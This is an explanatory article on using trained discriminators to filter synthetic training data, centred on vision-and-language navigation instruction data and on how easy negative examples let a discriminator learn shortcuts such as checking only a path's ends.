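# Discriminators as filters for synthetic training data, and how easy negatives mislead them

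## What is a learned filter for synthetic data, and why use one?

Synthetic training data consists of examples that a model or program produced, rather than ones people wrote or recorded. Developers use it when real examples are scarce or expensive to label. Much of it is flawed, so they often put a filter between the generator (the model that produces the examples) and the model that will train on them. A discriminator is one kind of learned filter. It is a classifier trained on good and bad examples, or on real and machine-made ones, and its score measures how much a new example resembles the first group rather than the second. The bad examples its developers choose largely determine what it learns to look for.

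Synthetic data can help even when it is unfiltered. In *Let Training Guide Selection*, Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 classes, and it got 76.0% of the test images right. When they added images from one of three image generators, accuracy rose to between 79.3% and 80.3%. Their own filter selects synthetic images by whether training on them pushes the model in a similar direction to training on real photographs. It removed about a quarter of the synthetic images and raised accuracy by another 0.6 to 1.1 points, a small gain compared with the first. Another method in the comparison, which picks images so that their overall statistics match those of the real set, did worse than deleting the same number at random for all three generators.

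The typical faults in generated text are invented facts, inconsistent reasoning and labels that do not fit the content, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A label that doesn't fit is hard to catch because the text and the label may each look fine alone.

A filtering run has four steps: generate candidates, score them, keep or discard each one, and train on what is left. In *Domain-Adaptation through Synthetic Data* (2026), for instance, a language model produced 31,777 question-and-answer pairs from German statutes. A reviewer prompt with access only to the statute text then removed about a quarter, leaving 23,905. The reviewer could discard pairs but not write new ones, so any variety in the final set had to come from the generator.

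### Room-to-Room and the speaker model

One example comes from vision-and-language navigation, the task of following written directions through a building using camera images. In *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Wu and colleagues (2017) built the Room-to-Room (R2R) dataset for this task from panoramic photographs of 90 real buildings. They sampled 7,189 paths, about 10 metres long on average and mostly leading from one room to another, and paid crowd workers to write three instructions for each. One instruction begins with a flight of stairs and a right turn, then continues, "Go past the bathroom and stop next to the bed." Writing all 21,567 instructions took over 400 workers around 1,600 hours in total, or roughly four and a half minutes per instruction.

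That is expensive for a dataset that is small by machine learning standards. Fried, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Speaker-Follower Models for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, responded by training a model to do the task in reverse. Their "speaker" takes a path, given as a sequence of views and movements, and writes an instruction word by word, always choosing the most likely next word. They trained it on the human pairs, sampled 178,000 new paths through the training houses (later papers usually say about 170,000), and had the speaker write an instruction for each.

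The new pairs raised a basic navigation agent's success rate from 19.9% to 24.6% in houses it had not trained on, where success means stopping within 3 metres of the goal. But Fried and colleagues acknowledged that the data was noisy, so they finished the agent's training on the human instructions alone. Gu, Stefani and colleagues (2022) report in *Vision-and-Language Navigation*, a survey of the field, that speakers of this type still became common practice, though the quality of their output is uneven.

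In *Multi-modal Discriminative Model for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Huang, Jain and colleagues (2019) counted 369 distinct words in the speaker's instructions, against 2,602 in the human training set, even though the synthetic set had about twelve times as many instructions. A small vocabulary isn't an error in itself, since common words can be enough to describe a route correctly. The more serious problem, which they found by reading the instructions, was that many had "little connection" to the path they were supposed to describe.

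Zhao, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *On the Evaluation of Vision-and-Language Navigation Instructions*, tested this directly by asking people to follow the instructions in a simulator. They used 340 paths in houses from the training set, and three people attempted each instruction. They tested instructions from Fried's speaker, a second speaker called EnvDrop, and Crafty, a program that fills in sentence templates. They also collected new human instructions and made deliberately flawed copies of them.

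| Instructions | Average words | People who reached the goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 54 | 75.1% |
| Human, with phrases dropped, repeated or reordered | 52 | 62.6% |
| Human, with directions swapped | 55 | 58.9% |
| Human, with objects or rooms swapped | 55 | 51.3% |
| EnvDrop speaker | 22 | 47.7% |
| Crafty templates | 71 | 43.6% |
| Fried's speaker | 25 | 42.3% |

People did better with sabotaged human directions than with the output of either speaker. Some of that gap may exist because the human texts were about twice as long and presumably held more clues to help people recover from errors. But length can't fully explain the gap, because Crafty's instructions were the longest and did about as badly as the speakers'. The trial also used held-out paths rather than the 170,000 synthetic pairs, so it measures the quality of the generator and only indirectly that of the dataset. Still,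 if fewer than half of attempts succeed in familiar houses, a training set from the same source very probably contains many bad pairs.

### Positives, negatives and shortcuts

Training a discriminator for this data requires positives, which are examples labelled good or real, and negatives, which are examples labelled bad, mismatched or machine-made. The human instructions and their paths already provide the positives, but the negatives have to be created, and there are two main ways to do this.

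The first is to use the generator's own output. The classifier learns to separate the human pairs, which are the positives, from the speaker's pairs, which are the negatives. Generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 design in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other, use this approach, and *AIGeN* (2024) applied GAN-like training to an instruction generator for navigation. Such negatives are meant to teach the discriminator about generator errors, the mistakes that this particular generator makes, because those are the ones the filter will have to catch.

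Everything the generator produces gets a negative label, so a good instruction from the speaker becomes a false negative. The discriminator can also use any habit of the speaker to tell the classes apart. Because the speaker has a 369-word vocabulary, a discriminator could probably classify many examples correctly by checking for words outside that list, without using the photographs. For a related reason, Zhao and colleagues kept generator output out of the training data for their own scoring model. They wanted to use the model to evaluate those same generators and did not want it to overfit to them.

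The alternative is to corrupt real examples by a fixed procedure. This produces rule-made negatives, and the discriminator has to separate matched pairs from mismatched ones. The simplest rule pairs an instruction with the path from another example. (If that example is in the same training batch, the result is an in-batch negative.) Both the instruction and the path are real, so the discriminator can't use writing style to identify the negatives, and it is supposed to learn the intended match, in this case whether the instruction describes the path. Huang and colleagues used rule-made negatives for their navigation discriminator, keeping each human instruction and altering its path. Generating wrong paths takes almost no effort when a map of the house is available.

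Whether the discriminator learns the match depends on the rule for making negatives. If we swap the two nouns in the instruction about the stairs and the bed, it becomes an instruction to go up the bed and stop next to the stairs, which anyone can reject without the photographs. This is an easy negative, one that a single superficial feature identifies. The odd wording is a shortcut because it separates the training classes without requiring the intended match. If we instead change "right" to "left", we get a hard negative, because the sentence still reads normally and only the photographs show that it is wrong. Zhao and colleagues aimed for hard negatives, such as those made by exchanging "bedroom" and "bathroom".

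Rules can also produce false negatives. One R2R instruction for an office building says to leave the room, turn left and "Go into the first room on your left", which must fit many other paths. The errors a rule introduces also may not resemble the generator's errors. The wayfinding trial gives some reason to doubt that they do, since a typical speaker instruction was harder to follow than a human one with its directions or landmarks swapped, presumably because the speaker instruction had more errors or left more out.

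### Measuring a discriminator with AUC

In the ideal case a discriminator's score tracks a density ratio, that is, how much more probable an example is among the positives than among the negatives. The usual measure of how well the score separates the two groups is AUC, short for area under the ROC curve. It equals the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative:

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(x^{+}) > s(x^{-})\big)$$

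where $s$ is the score and ties count as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ordering gives 100%.

Suppose a discriminator gives three positives the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negatives the scores 0.6 and 0.2. The positive scores higher in five of the six positive–negative pairs (all except 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 83%. Replacing the negative that scored 0.6 with an easier one that scores 0.1 raises the AUC to 100%, even though the discriminator hasn't changed. An AUC therefore means little unless we know which negatives were used to compute it.

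It also leaves out the threshold. With the original five examples and a cutoff of 0.5, the filter keeps two good examples and one bad one, and discards a good one. Raising the cutoff to 0.65 removes the bad example but doesn't recover the discarded good one.

### Other kinds of filter

Fixed rules need the fewest resources. *BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, discards text with repetitive passages, strange characters, unusual word counts or references to other companies' AI systems. Zhao and colleagues paraphrased human instructions by translating them into another language and back. They kept a paraphrase only if its word overlap with the original was between 0.25 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, which drops both garbled versions and near-copies. It is always clear why an example failed a rule like this, but none of these rules checks whether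 an instruction matches a path.

A second option is to measure how probable the text is under a language model. *BhashaKritika* does this with perplexity, which is high when the text is improbable. It set the cutoff for each language at the 80th percentile of a clean validation set, so a fifth of that clean text exceeded the cutoff. It then raised the cutoff by hand for languages where good text kept getting flagged. Because perplexity measures fluency, it can miss a fluent instruction that describes the wrong house. Perplexity seems a particularly poor fit for Fried's speaker, which already picks the most likely word at every step.

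A language model prompted to judge data needs no negative examples, because the prompt states the criteria. *DKL* (2026) used Llama 3.1 70B to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10 and kept only those rated 10, which discarded 26% of one dataset and 32% of another. This removed about 71% of the pairs that human annotators had identified as ill-formed, but the rest passed even at the strictest possible threshold.

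The distinction between a judge and a discriminator is not always clear. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes two well-known classifiers for language-model training text. The FineWeb-Edu classifier learned from quality scores that Llama 3 70B assigned. The DCLM classifier is a plain two-class discriminator, with instruction data written by language models as positives and ordinary web pages as negatives. Its positives can be machine-written because "positive" only means the kind of text the developers want more of.

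Another way to filter navigation instructions is to have an agent follow each one and see where it ends up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language-Guided Navigation Learning with Self-Refining Data Flywheel*, compared this method with two other filters. They generated instructions for 783 paths, kept the 400 that each filter ranked highest, and measured how closely those resembled human instructions for the same paths. Their measures included SPICE, which compares the objects and relations mentioned, and SPICE-D, which also accounts for directions.

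| Filter | SPICE | SPICE-D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 23.7 | 28.4 |
| Image–text similarity (CLIP) | 24.4 | 28.7 |
| Multimodal language model as judge (Mantis) | 23.6 | 28.2 |
| Agent follows the instruction | 25.4 | 30.6 |

Using Mantis as the judge did not help, though it is a small model by current standards and a stronger one might do better. Wang and colleagues then used the agent as a filter to build a set of 20 million instructions containing over 10,000 distinct words. An agent trained on this set scored 78% on the R2R test, compared with 76% for people, on a measure of success that penalises detours. The speaker's poor instructions therefore reflect the limits of models at the time.

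Wang and colleagues did not include a discriminator trained on negatives in that comparison. Zhao and colleagues had made a similar comparison with a learned scoring model in 2021, using the weaker agents of the time. On machine-generated instructions, the model and the average result of three agents predicted human success about equally well, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of around 0.25 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The model agreed better than the agents with people's ratings of the instructions' quality.

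## What does a discriminator's score measure?

A discriminator's score compares how common an example is in two sets of data. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of example $x$ among the positives and $q(x)$ its probability among the negatives, and suppose that the training set has equal numbers of both. The discriminator outputs $D(x)$, a number between 0 and 1 that estimates the probability that $x$ is a positive. Under the usual training loss, cross-entropy, a positive adds $-\log D(x)$ to the total and a negative adds $-\log(1-D(x))$. On average, then, $x$ contributes an amount proportional to

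$$-p(x)\log D(x) - q(x)\log\big(1-D(x)\big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives the best possible output:

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}, \qquad \log\frac{D^*(x)}{1-D^*(x)} = \log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The left side of the second equation is the log-odds, the raw number that most classifiers compute before converting it to a probability. An ideal discriminator's log-odds therefore equal the log of the density ratio. A score of 0.5 means that $x$ is equally common in both classes, and 0.8 means that it is four times as common among the positives. (Unequal class sizes add a constant to the log-odds, which doesn't affect the ranking.)

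The formula has no term for quality or for whether an instruction describes its path, and a high score doesn't mean that an example is typical of the positives. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) points out that ranking by $p/q$ favours examples that are far from the negatives as well as close to the positives. A kind of example that makes up 1% of both classes scores 0.5, while one that makes up only 0.01% of the positives scores 0.99 if it makes up 0.0001% of the negatives.

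Some discriminators learn from pairs instead, each consisting of a good and a bad response to the same prompt. The loss then depends only on the difference between the two scores. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, who train a language model with such a discriminator, proved that the best score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

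$$r^*(x,y) = \log\frac{\tau(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)} + c(x)$$

Here $\tau$ is the distribution of good responses, $q$ is the distribution of bad ones, and $c(x)$ can be any number that is the same for all responses to the prompt. The proof is that, for any two responses $i$ and $j$, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by $\log(\tau_i/q_i) - \log(\tau_j/q_j)$, and the formula meets this condition for every pair at once. Because $c(x)$ can differ between prompts, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. Filtering the whole dataset with a single cutoff could therefore discard every response to one prompt and keep every response to another.

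Ma and colleagues also give a small example of how the meaning of the score depends on the negatives. Suppose 80% of the good responses are type A and 20% are type B, while the negatives are 20% A and 80% B. The ideal scores for A and B then differ by log 16, or 2.77. If the negatives change to 35% A and 65% B, the difference shrinks to 2.01, even though the good responses are the same.

### An example with two features

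As an example with invented numbers, suppose an instruction can be right or wrong about the ends of a path (where it starts and stops) and about its middle. In real pairs, the ends fit 95% of the time and the middle fits 80%. The negatives pair each instruction with some other path, so the ends and the middle each fit 5% of the time. If the two features are independent within each class, their likelihood ratios multiply.

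Suppose the generator produces a pair with good ends and a garbled middle. Good ends occur in 95% of positives and 5% of negatives, a ratio of 19. A garbled middle occurs in 20% of positives and 95% of negatives, a ratio of about 0.21. Multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 19 × (0.20/0.95) = 4, which is a score of 0.80. A filter with a cutoff of 0.5 would keep this pair.

If the negatives instead keep the real path's ends and shuffle its middle, their ends fit as often as those of real pairs. The ends then don't help distinguish real pairs from negatives, and the odds fall to 0.21, a score of 0.17. The table gives the scores for all four kinds of pair, both for this model and for one that uses only the ends.

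| Pair being scored | Ideal score, substituted paths as negatives | Same negatives, model reads only the ends | Ideal score, shuffled middles as negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ends and middle fit | 0.997 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Ends fit, middle garbled | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Ends wrong, middle fits | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Ends and middle wrong | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

A discriminator trained with shuffled middles as negatives misses a different error: it gives a pair with the wrong ends a score of 0.94. Trained on both kinds of negative in equal numbers, it scores a garbled middle 0.29 and wrong ends 0.62, so a cutoff of 0.5 would still let the wrong ends through.

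With substituted paths, the ideal discriminator and the ends-only model also make the same decision on every pair at a cutoff of 0.5, so both classify 95% of the training examples correctly. Their AUCs differ slightly, at 98.6% for the ideal discriminator and 95.0% for the ends-only model, but someone who saw only the 95.0% would probably think it was a good result.

### Three causes of failure

A discriminator could give the garbled pair a high score for three different reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

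One reason a garbled pair can score high is that the negatives make the intended match nearly irrelevant, even to an ideal classifier. With substituted paths as negatives, the ideal score for the garbled pair is 0.80. A larger network or more data of the same kind would only bring the score closer to 0.80, so the developers have to change the negatives. Easier negatives would raise the ideal score further, to 0.995 if the ends of the substituted paths fit only 0.1% of the time.

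A discriminator can also learn one sufficient feature and never learn the others, even though an ideal classifier would use them. This is how it ends up with a score of 0.95 instead of 0.80. In cross-entropy training, the size of each correction depends on the gap between the label and the current score. That gap starts at 0.5. In the example, once the network has learned to use the ends, the average gap is 0.095, so the corrections that could teach it to use the middle are about a fifth of their initial size. If the ends separated the classes perfectly, the corrections would shrink towards zero.

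*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation and demonstrated it in images. A network was trained on images with an added feature that revealed their class. It classified new images perfectly if they had the feature, but failed on the unaltered originals. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) reports the effect in a small network trained to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both coordinates. After the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate them, it used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, a different optimiser, a different architecture and several standard regularisation methods all failed to make the network use the vertical coordinate again.

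The remaining cause is that the generator's outputs may resemble neither training class. The formula for $D^*$ applies only where positives or negatives occur. Elsewhere the training data doesn't constrain the score, and the network extrapolates. This can happen with navigation data when the negatives are human instructions with altered paths. The speakers in Zhao and colleagues' trial produced instructions less than half as long as the human ones, so a discriminator trained this way would have had few training examples like the speakers' text.

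There are theoretical limits on how well any method can cope with this. Amalanshu, Squires and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Expected Log Density Ratios*, studied the average of $\log(p/q)$ over samples from a third distribution. Their limits use the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another by averaging the log density ratio over samples from the first. Even if a method knows $p$ and $q$ exactly, its guaranteed confidence interval from $N$ samples of the third distribution will, with high probability, be at least as wide as

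$$\mathrm{KL}(p_*\|p) + \mathrm{KL}(p_*\|q) - 2\log N$$

where $p_*$ is the third distribution. The further the samples are from both classes, the wider the interval, and a thousand times as many samples lower this bound by only about 14. This is a result about averages with no assumptions about the data's structure, so it is only indirect evidence about the score of a single instruction. Amalanshu and colleagues also found that adding samples from the third distribution to training usually reduced the error in tests on text, images and simulated physics. For a filter, that would mean including some of the generator's output in training. Labelling all of it negative is one way to do so, though it brings back the problem of false negatives.

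### When the classes are too far apart

A score can rank examples well and still be a poor estimate of the density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call one form of this the density-chasm problem. When positives and negatives are very different, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly even if its estimate of the ratio is badly wrong, and improving the estimate then barely lowers the loss. In their tests, estimates became unreliable once the KL divergence between the classes passed roughly 20 nats (units of natural logarithm). At 20 nats, a typical positive is about $e^{20}$, or nearly half a billion, times as probable under $p$ as under $q$.

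One demonstration used a classifier to compare a very narrow bell curve with a wide one. With 10,000 samples the estimate was still far from the truth, and exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. Neither the network nor the optimiser could be at fault, because the classifier could represent the exact answer and a simple search found the best value of its one adjustable parameter.

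*Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (Choi, Liao and Ermon, 2021) gives a simple explanation. Take two bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred at $m$ and $-m$. The true log ratio at $x$ is $2mx$, a straight line with slope $2m$. If every positive in the sample lies above zero and every negative below, a steeper line always gives a lower loss, so training pushes the slope towards infinity. Only samples on the wrong side of zero can stop it. At 20 nats ($m \approx 3.2$), roughly one positive in 1,300 is on the wrong side, and at 50 nats, one in 3.5 million.

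In Choi and colleagues' example, every positive slope puts the examples in the same order, so a filter that uses only the ranking would lose nothing. The ranking is more likely to be wrong when it depends on several features, because the classifier then has to weigh them correctly against each other. Shortcuts can also arise without a large gap between the classes. In the two-feature example with substituted paths, the classes are only 4.6 nats apart, far below the level at which Rhodes and colleagues found problems.

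Rhodes and colleagues' solution was to build a chain of intermediate distributions from $p$ to $q$ and train a classifier on each neighbouring pair. If the chain is $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_m$, with $p_0 = p$ and $p_m = q$, then

$$\frac{p_0(x)}{p_m(x)} = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_1(x)} \times \frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)} \times \cdots \times \frac{p_{m-1}(x)}{p_m(x)}$$

The method is called telescoping estimation because the intermediate terms cancel. An intermediate example can be a weighted blend of a positive and a negative. It can also be made by replacing the positive's parts with the negative's, one more at each step, and a navigation version could do this with the steps of a path. Each classifier then has to separate two similar sets, so a crude estimate isn't enough. On the bell-curve problem, the chain of classifiers did better with 100 samples than a single classifier did with 100,000. The chain also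 gave accurate estimates at up to 80 nats in a problem with 320 dimensions.

Rhodes and colleagues pointed out a weakness in their method. Each classifier trains only on its own two neighbouring sets, but scoring an example requires running every classifier in the chain on it. They did not find this to be a problem in their experiments, but three years later all three co-wrote *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (Srivastava, Han and colleagues, 2023), which showed that it could cause large errors. For two bell curves with a true KL divergence of 200 nats, a single classifier estimated 22 and the chain 136. The paper's alternative trains one classifier on all the sets at once, to tell the positives, the negatives and the intermediate sets apart. It estimated 203, but was less accurate on some harder problems, including one where it gave 120 for a true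 value of 100.

Yadin, Elata and Michaeli (2024), in *Classification Diffusion Models*, report that the telescoping chain works for handwritten digits but fails on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. They attribute the failure to the same mismatch, along with small errors that accumulate along the chain. A recent survey, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (2026), still lists accumulated error as a drawback of the method. Later versions replace the separate steps with a continuous path, but according to *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026), most of them need computationally intensive numerical integration, which the paper tries to avoid with a one-step approximation. A chain between the two classes also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar generator outputs, because Amalanshu and colleagues' limits apply to any method.

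### From a score to a filter

There are three common ways to use scores to decide which examples to keep. A threshold keeps everything that scores above a fixed value. A top-fraction filter keeps a set share, such as the best 20%, so its threshold depends on the batch. The third method keeps each example with a probability proportional to its density ratio. The choice of method affects how varied the remaining data is.

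Suppose half of a generator's instructions are long and half are short, while human-written instructions are 80% long and 20% short. If the generator's own outputs are the negatives, the density ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for long instructions and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for short ones. Setting a threshold at a ratio of 1 or keeping the top half removes every short instruction. The proportional rule keeps all the long instructions and a quarter of the short ones (0.4/1.6), which restores the human mix of 80% to 20% but discards 37.5% of the data.

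Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, applied the proportional rule to image generators. Under their scheme the probability of keeping $x$ is

$$a(x) = \frac{1}{M}\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}$$

where $g$ is the generator's distribution and $M$ is the largest value that the ratio takes. With exact ratios, and a generator that can produce everything in the real data, the examples that remain follow the real distribution exactly. A threshold doesn't have this property. Azadi and colleagues note that an example the generator produces too often should still appear sometimes, whereas a threshold may remove it completely. In their illustration, thresholding left too few examples in the tails of the distribution.

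In a test with 25 clusters of points, Azadi and colleagues' filter raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90%, and the average number of clusters covered stayed at 24.8. On more realistic data, the unadjusted rule rejects almost everything, because a single example with a very high ratio makes $M$ huge. Under that rule, 98.9% of 20,000 generated samples had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of acceptance. Azadi and colleagues therefore added a constant that raises the acceptance rate, but the exact guarantee no longer holds.

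In *Optimal Budgeted Rejection Sampling for Generative Models*, Verine, Pydi and colleagues (2023) worked out the best rule for a developer who can reject only a certain number of samples. The rule multiplies the acceptance probabilities by a constant and caps them at 1. In the example with long and short instructions, a developer who wants to keep 80% of the data should accept all the long ones and 60% of the short ones, so that 62.5% of the kept instructions are long. They proved that no other rule with the same acceptance rate gets closer to the real distribution, under a broad family of distance measures. They also proved that the rule raises quality at any given level of diversity.

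Top-fraction filters can instead move the data away from the positives. Nait Saada and colleagues trained language models on the highest-scoring part of a web crawl, using several curated datasets as positives. For most of these datasets, keeping smaller fractions at first made the models better at predicting the curated text, then made them worse. With two of the datasets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the curated text worse than a model trained on the unfiltered crawl. The filter had selected text like the part of the curated set that least resembled the crawl. A strict filter therefore narrows the data, though this isn't necessarily bad, since accuracy on a science-question benchmark generally still went up. A resampling method that aims to match the positives stayed closer to them.

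The proportional rule is harder to justify with rule-made negatives, because the discriminator then estimates $p/q$ instead of $p/g$. The kept examples follow a distribution proportional to $g(x)\,p(x)/q(x)$, which equals the real distribution only if the rule-made negatives have the same distribution as the generator's outputs. Even when the negatives come from the generator, the method needs a nearly optimal discriminator, which *Subsampling Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes as hard to guarantee in practice.

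These filters can only discard samples. *Collaborative Sampling in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) instead uses the discriminator to modify them.

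## How did a discriminator for navigation data learn a shortcut?

Huang and colleagues noticed that many of the speaker's instructions described the start and end of the path clearly but were garbled in the middle. A filter for this data therefore has to compare the middle of the instruction with the middle of the path. An early version of their discriminator apparently did not do this, although it did well on the kind of negatives it was trained on.

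### From words and photographs to one score

The discriminator has two encoders. One takes the words of the instruction and produces a vector for each word, and the other takes the panoramas along the path and produces a vector for each location. Both are bidirectional LSTMs, networks that process a sequence forwards and backwards, so each vector can also carry information about the words or locations before and after it.

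The model then multiplies every word vector by every location vector, which gives a similarity matrix with one row per word and one column per location:

$$A = H_X H_V^{\top}$$

Here $H_X$ contains the word vectors and $H_V$ the location vectors. R2R instructions average 29 words and the paths have five to seven locations, so a typical matrix is tall and narrow.

Two more steps reduce the matrix to one number. For each word $l$, the model takes a weighted average of its row, using softmax weights, which add up to 1 and favour the largest entries:

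$$c_l = \sum_j \frac{e^{A_{lj}}}{\sum_k e^{A_{lk}}}\,A_{lj}$$

A word gets a high value if it matches at least one location well. The model then averages these values over all the words, this time using softmin weights, which favour the smallest ones:

$$\text{score} = \sum_l \frac{e^{-c_l}}{\sum_k e^{-c_k}}\,c_l$$

The worst-matched words therefore count most. The training objective pushes this score up for real pairs and down for altered ones.

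An invented example uses the instruction "Leave the bedroom, walk past the piano and then the stairs, and stop in the kitchen." In this example, only the four landmark words matter, and each has a similarity of 3 with a location that shows its landmark and 0 with any other location. The table shows how this instruction scores against a path that wrongly ends in a study.

| Word | Location 1: bedroom | Location 2: piano | Location 3: stairs | Location 4: study | Value after softmax | Softmin weight |
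| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| bedroom | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.06 |
| piano | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.06 |
| stairs | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.06 |
| kitchen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |

In each of the first three rows, the softmax gives the 3 a weight of 0.87, and 0.87 × 3 = 2.61. "Kitchen" matches nothing and gets 82% of the softmin weight, so the pair's score is only 0.47. A plain average of the four values would be 1.96. If the path does end in the kitchen, all four words score 2.61, and so does the pair.

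Neither averaging step uses the order of the locations. If we swap the piano and stairs columns, every row still contains the same numbers and the score doesn't change. The model can detect a wrong order only through its encoders. A location's vector depends on its neighbours, so reordering the path can change the similarities themselves. The encoders have to learn to use this dependence during training.

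Later systems have taken the order of landmarks into account when scoring paths. *TRAVEL* (2025), which uses pretrained models and no navigation training, has a language model list an instruction's landmarks in order. It then scores each candidate path with a procedure similar to finding the longest common subsequence, the largest set of items that appear in the same order in both sequences. In the example, a path that passes the stairs before the piano could match at most three of the four landmarks.

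### Three rules for wrong paths

Huang and colleagues made their negatives by changing the path according to one of three rules:

- **Path substitution** replaces the path with another one from the same house.
- **A random walk** has the same number of locations as the original and keeps either its start or its end. The other end has to be far from the original path.
- **Partial reordering** keeps the first and last locations and shuffles the ones between them.

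The table applies these rules to the example. The last column shows the scores the simplified model above would give, with encoders that ignore order.

| Path | Locations | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real | bedroom, piano, stairs, kitchen | 2.61 |
| Substituted | garage, laundry room, hallway, balcony | 0 |
| Random walk, same start | bedroom, piano, hallway, balcony | 0.18 |
| Random walk, same end | garage, laundry room, stairs, kitchen | 0.18 |
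| Shuffled middle | bedroom, stairs, piano, kitchen | 2.61 |

The same team reused these rules in a follow-up, *Transferable Representation Learning in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Huang, Jain and colleagues, 2019). They set the minimum distance for random walks at 5 metres and made ten negatives for every positive: four substituted paths, three random walks and three shuffles. They ranked substituted paths as the easiest, since any connection with the instruction is a coincidence. Random walks are harder because one end is right, and shuffles are hardest because they contain exactly the same views as the real path.

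Huang and colleagues argued that rooms and routes are so distinctive that an instruction is very unlikely to fit an altered path. That is plausible for substituted paths but less so for some shuffled ones. Swapping two middle locations a few steps apart in the same hallway may barely change what the instruction should mention. Some shuffled negatives are probably close to false negatives, so even a discriminator that judged the match perfectly would probably not reach an AUC of 100%.

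### Why 83% was misleading

In preliminary tests, Huang and colleagues trained the discriminator with substituted paths as the only negatives. It reached an AUC of 83% on new pairs with the same kind of negative, but 64.5% when the negatives were shuffles and random walks.

Their explanation is that the first or last location is usually enough to reject a substituted path. If the instruction begins by leaving a bedroom and the path begins in a bathroom, the model can reject the path without checking the rest. Shuffles and random walks may require comparing the whole instruction with the whole path, and a model trained on substituted paths could usually succeed without learning to do that. The earlier two-feature example works the same way.

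The model could have scored 64.5%, which is above chance, without being able to check the middle. A random walk has one wrong end, so a model that looks only at the ends can still catch some walks. AUC on a mixed test is the average of the AUCs for each kind of negative, weighted by how common each kind is. If the test contained equal numbers of shuffles and walks, 50% on shuffles and 79% on walks would give 64.5%. Huang and colleagues did not report the two separately, so the model may have had some ability to detect shuffles or none.

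The softmin step doesn't rule out this shortcut, because giving weight to every word doesn't guarantee that the model checks every word's meaning. If each vector described only its own word or location, a single unmatched word in the middle of the instruction should lower the score. But the encoders can spread information along the whole sequence, so the vector for "piano" can also contain information about how the instruction begins, and the vector for the second location can contain information about the first. The network could then make every row of the matrix reflect whether the ends of the instruction fit the ends of the path.

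The labels also allow the discriminator to learn a shortcut. Each label applies to a whole pair and doesn't show which word or location is wrong, so the discriminator can rely on any feature that predicts the label. *Generating Vision-Language Navigation Instructions Incorporated Fine-Grained Alignment Annotations* (2025) says earlier navigation work usually matched whole pairs because datasets with finer labels are scarce. It proposes generating instructions with these finer labels.

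### Easy negatives as a first stage

After the preliminary result, Huang and colleagues removed substituted paths from the test and compared different combinations of negatives in training.

| Negatives used in training | AUC on shuffles and random walks |
| --- | --- |
| Substituted paths only | 64.5% |
| Only one of the two harder kinds | 60.5% and 63.1% |
| Shuffles and random walks | 66.0% |
| Substituted paths and one harder kind | 70.8% and 72.1% |
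| All three, mixed | 72.0% |
| Substituted paths first, then the two harder kinds | 76.2% |

The position of the 66.0% result in this table is an inference. Huang and colleagues write that shuffles and random walks alone did not perform as well as combinations that included substituted paths, and 66.0% is the only result for two kinds of negative that is clearly lower than the rest.

The results don't support dropping the easy negatives to fix the shortcut. Training on substituted paths alone produced a better model than training on either harder kind alone, though the margins were small and each model trained on one harder kind was also tested on the other. More importantly, adding substituted paths to the two harder kinds raised the AUC by 6 points, even though the test contained no substituted paths. Once the mixture included substituted paths and one harder kind, adding the other made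 little or no difference.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the simple mismatches give the model a good starting point for learning the difficult ones. The scoring formula may explain why. Early in training, the encoders have not yet learned to represent order usefully, so a real path and its shuffled copy get nearly the same score regardless of which words match which photographs. Training pushes one score up and the other down, so the two corrections largely cancel and the model learns little about what a piano looks like. A substituted path shows different rooms, so the corrections can strengthen the link between "piano" and photographs of pianos while weakening its link with photographs of laundry rooms. Once the model has learned those links, it can use them to learn whether the rooms appear in the right order.

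To test the idea, they used curriculum learning, which means training on easy examples before hard ones. The model trained first on substituted paths, then only on shuffles and random walks. It reached 76.2%, compared with 72.0% when all three were mixed from the start, and they used this version of the discriminator to score the speaker's data.

The order of training may not explain the whole gain. In its final stage, the curriculum model trained only on the two kinds of negative that appear in the test, while the mixed model was still training partly on substituted paths. The model trained only on those two harder kinds is a better comparison for judging the value of the easy stage. It reached only 66.0%, about 10 points less than the curriculum model. Both comparisons rest on single reported figures, with no indication of how much they would vary if the training were repeated.

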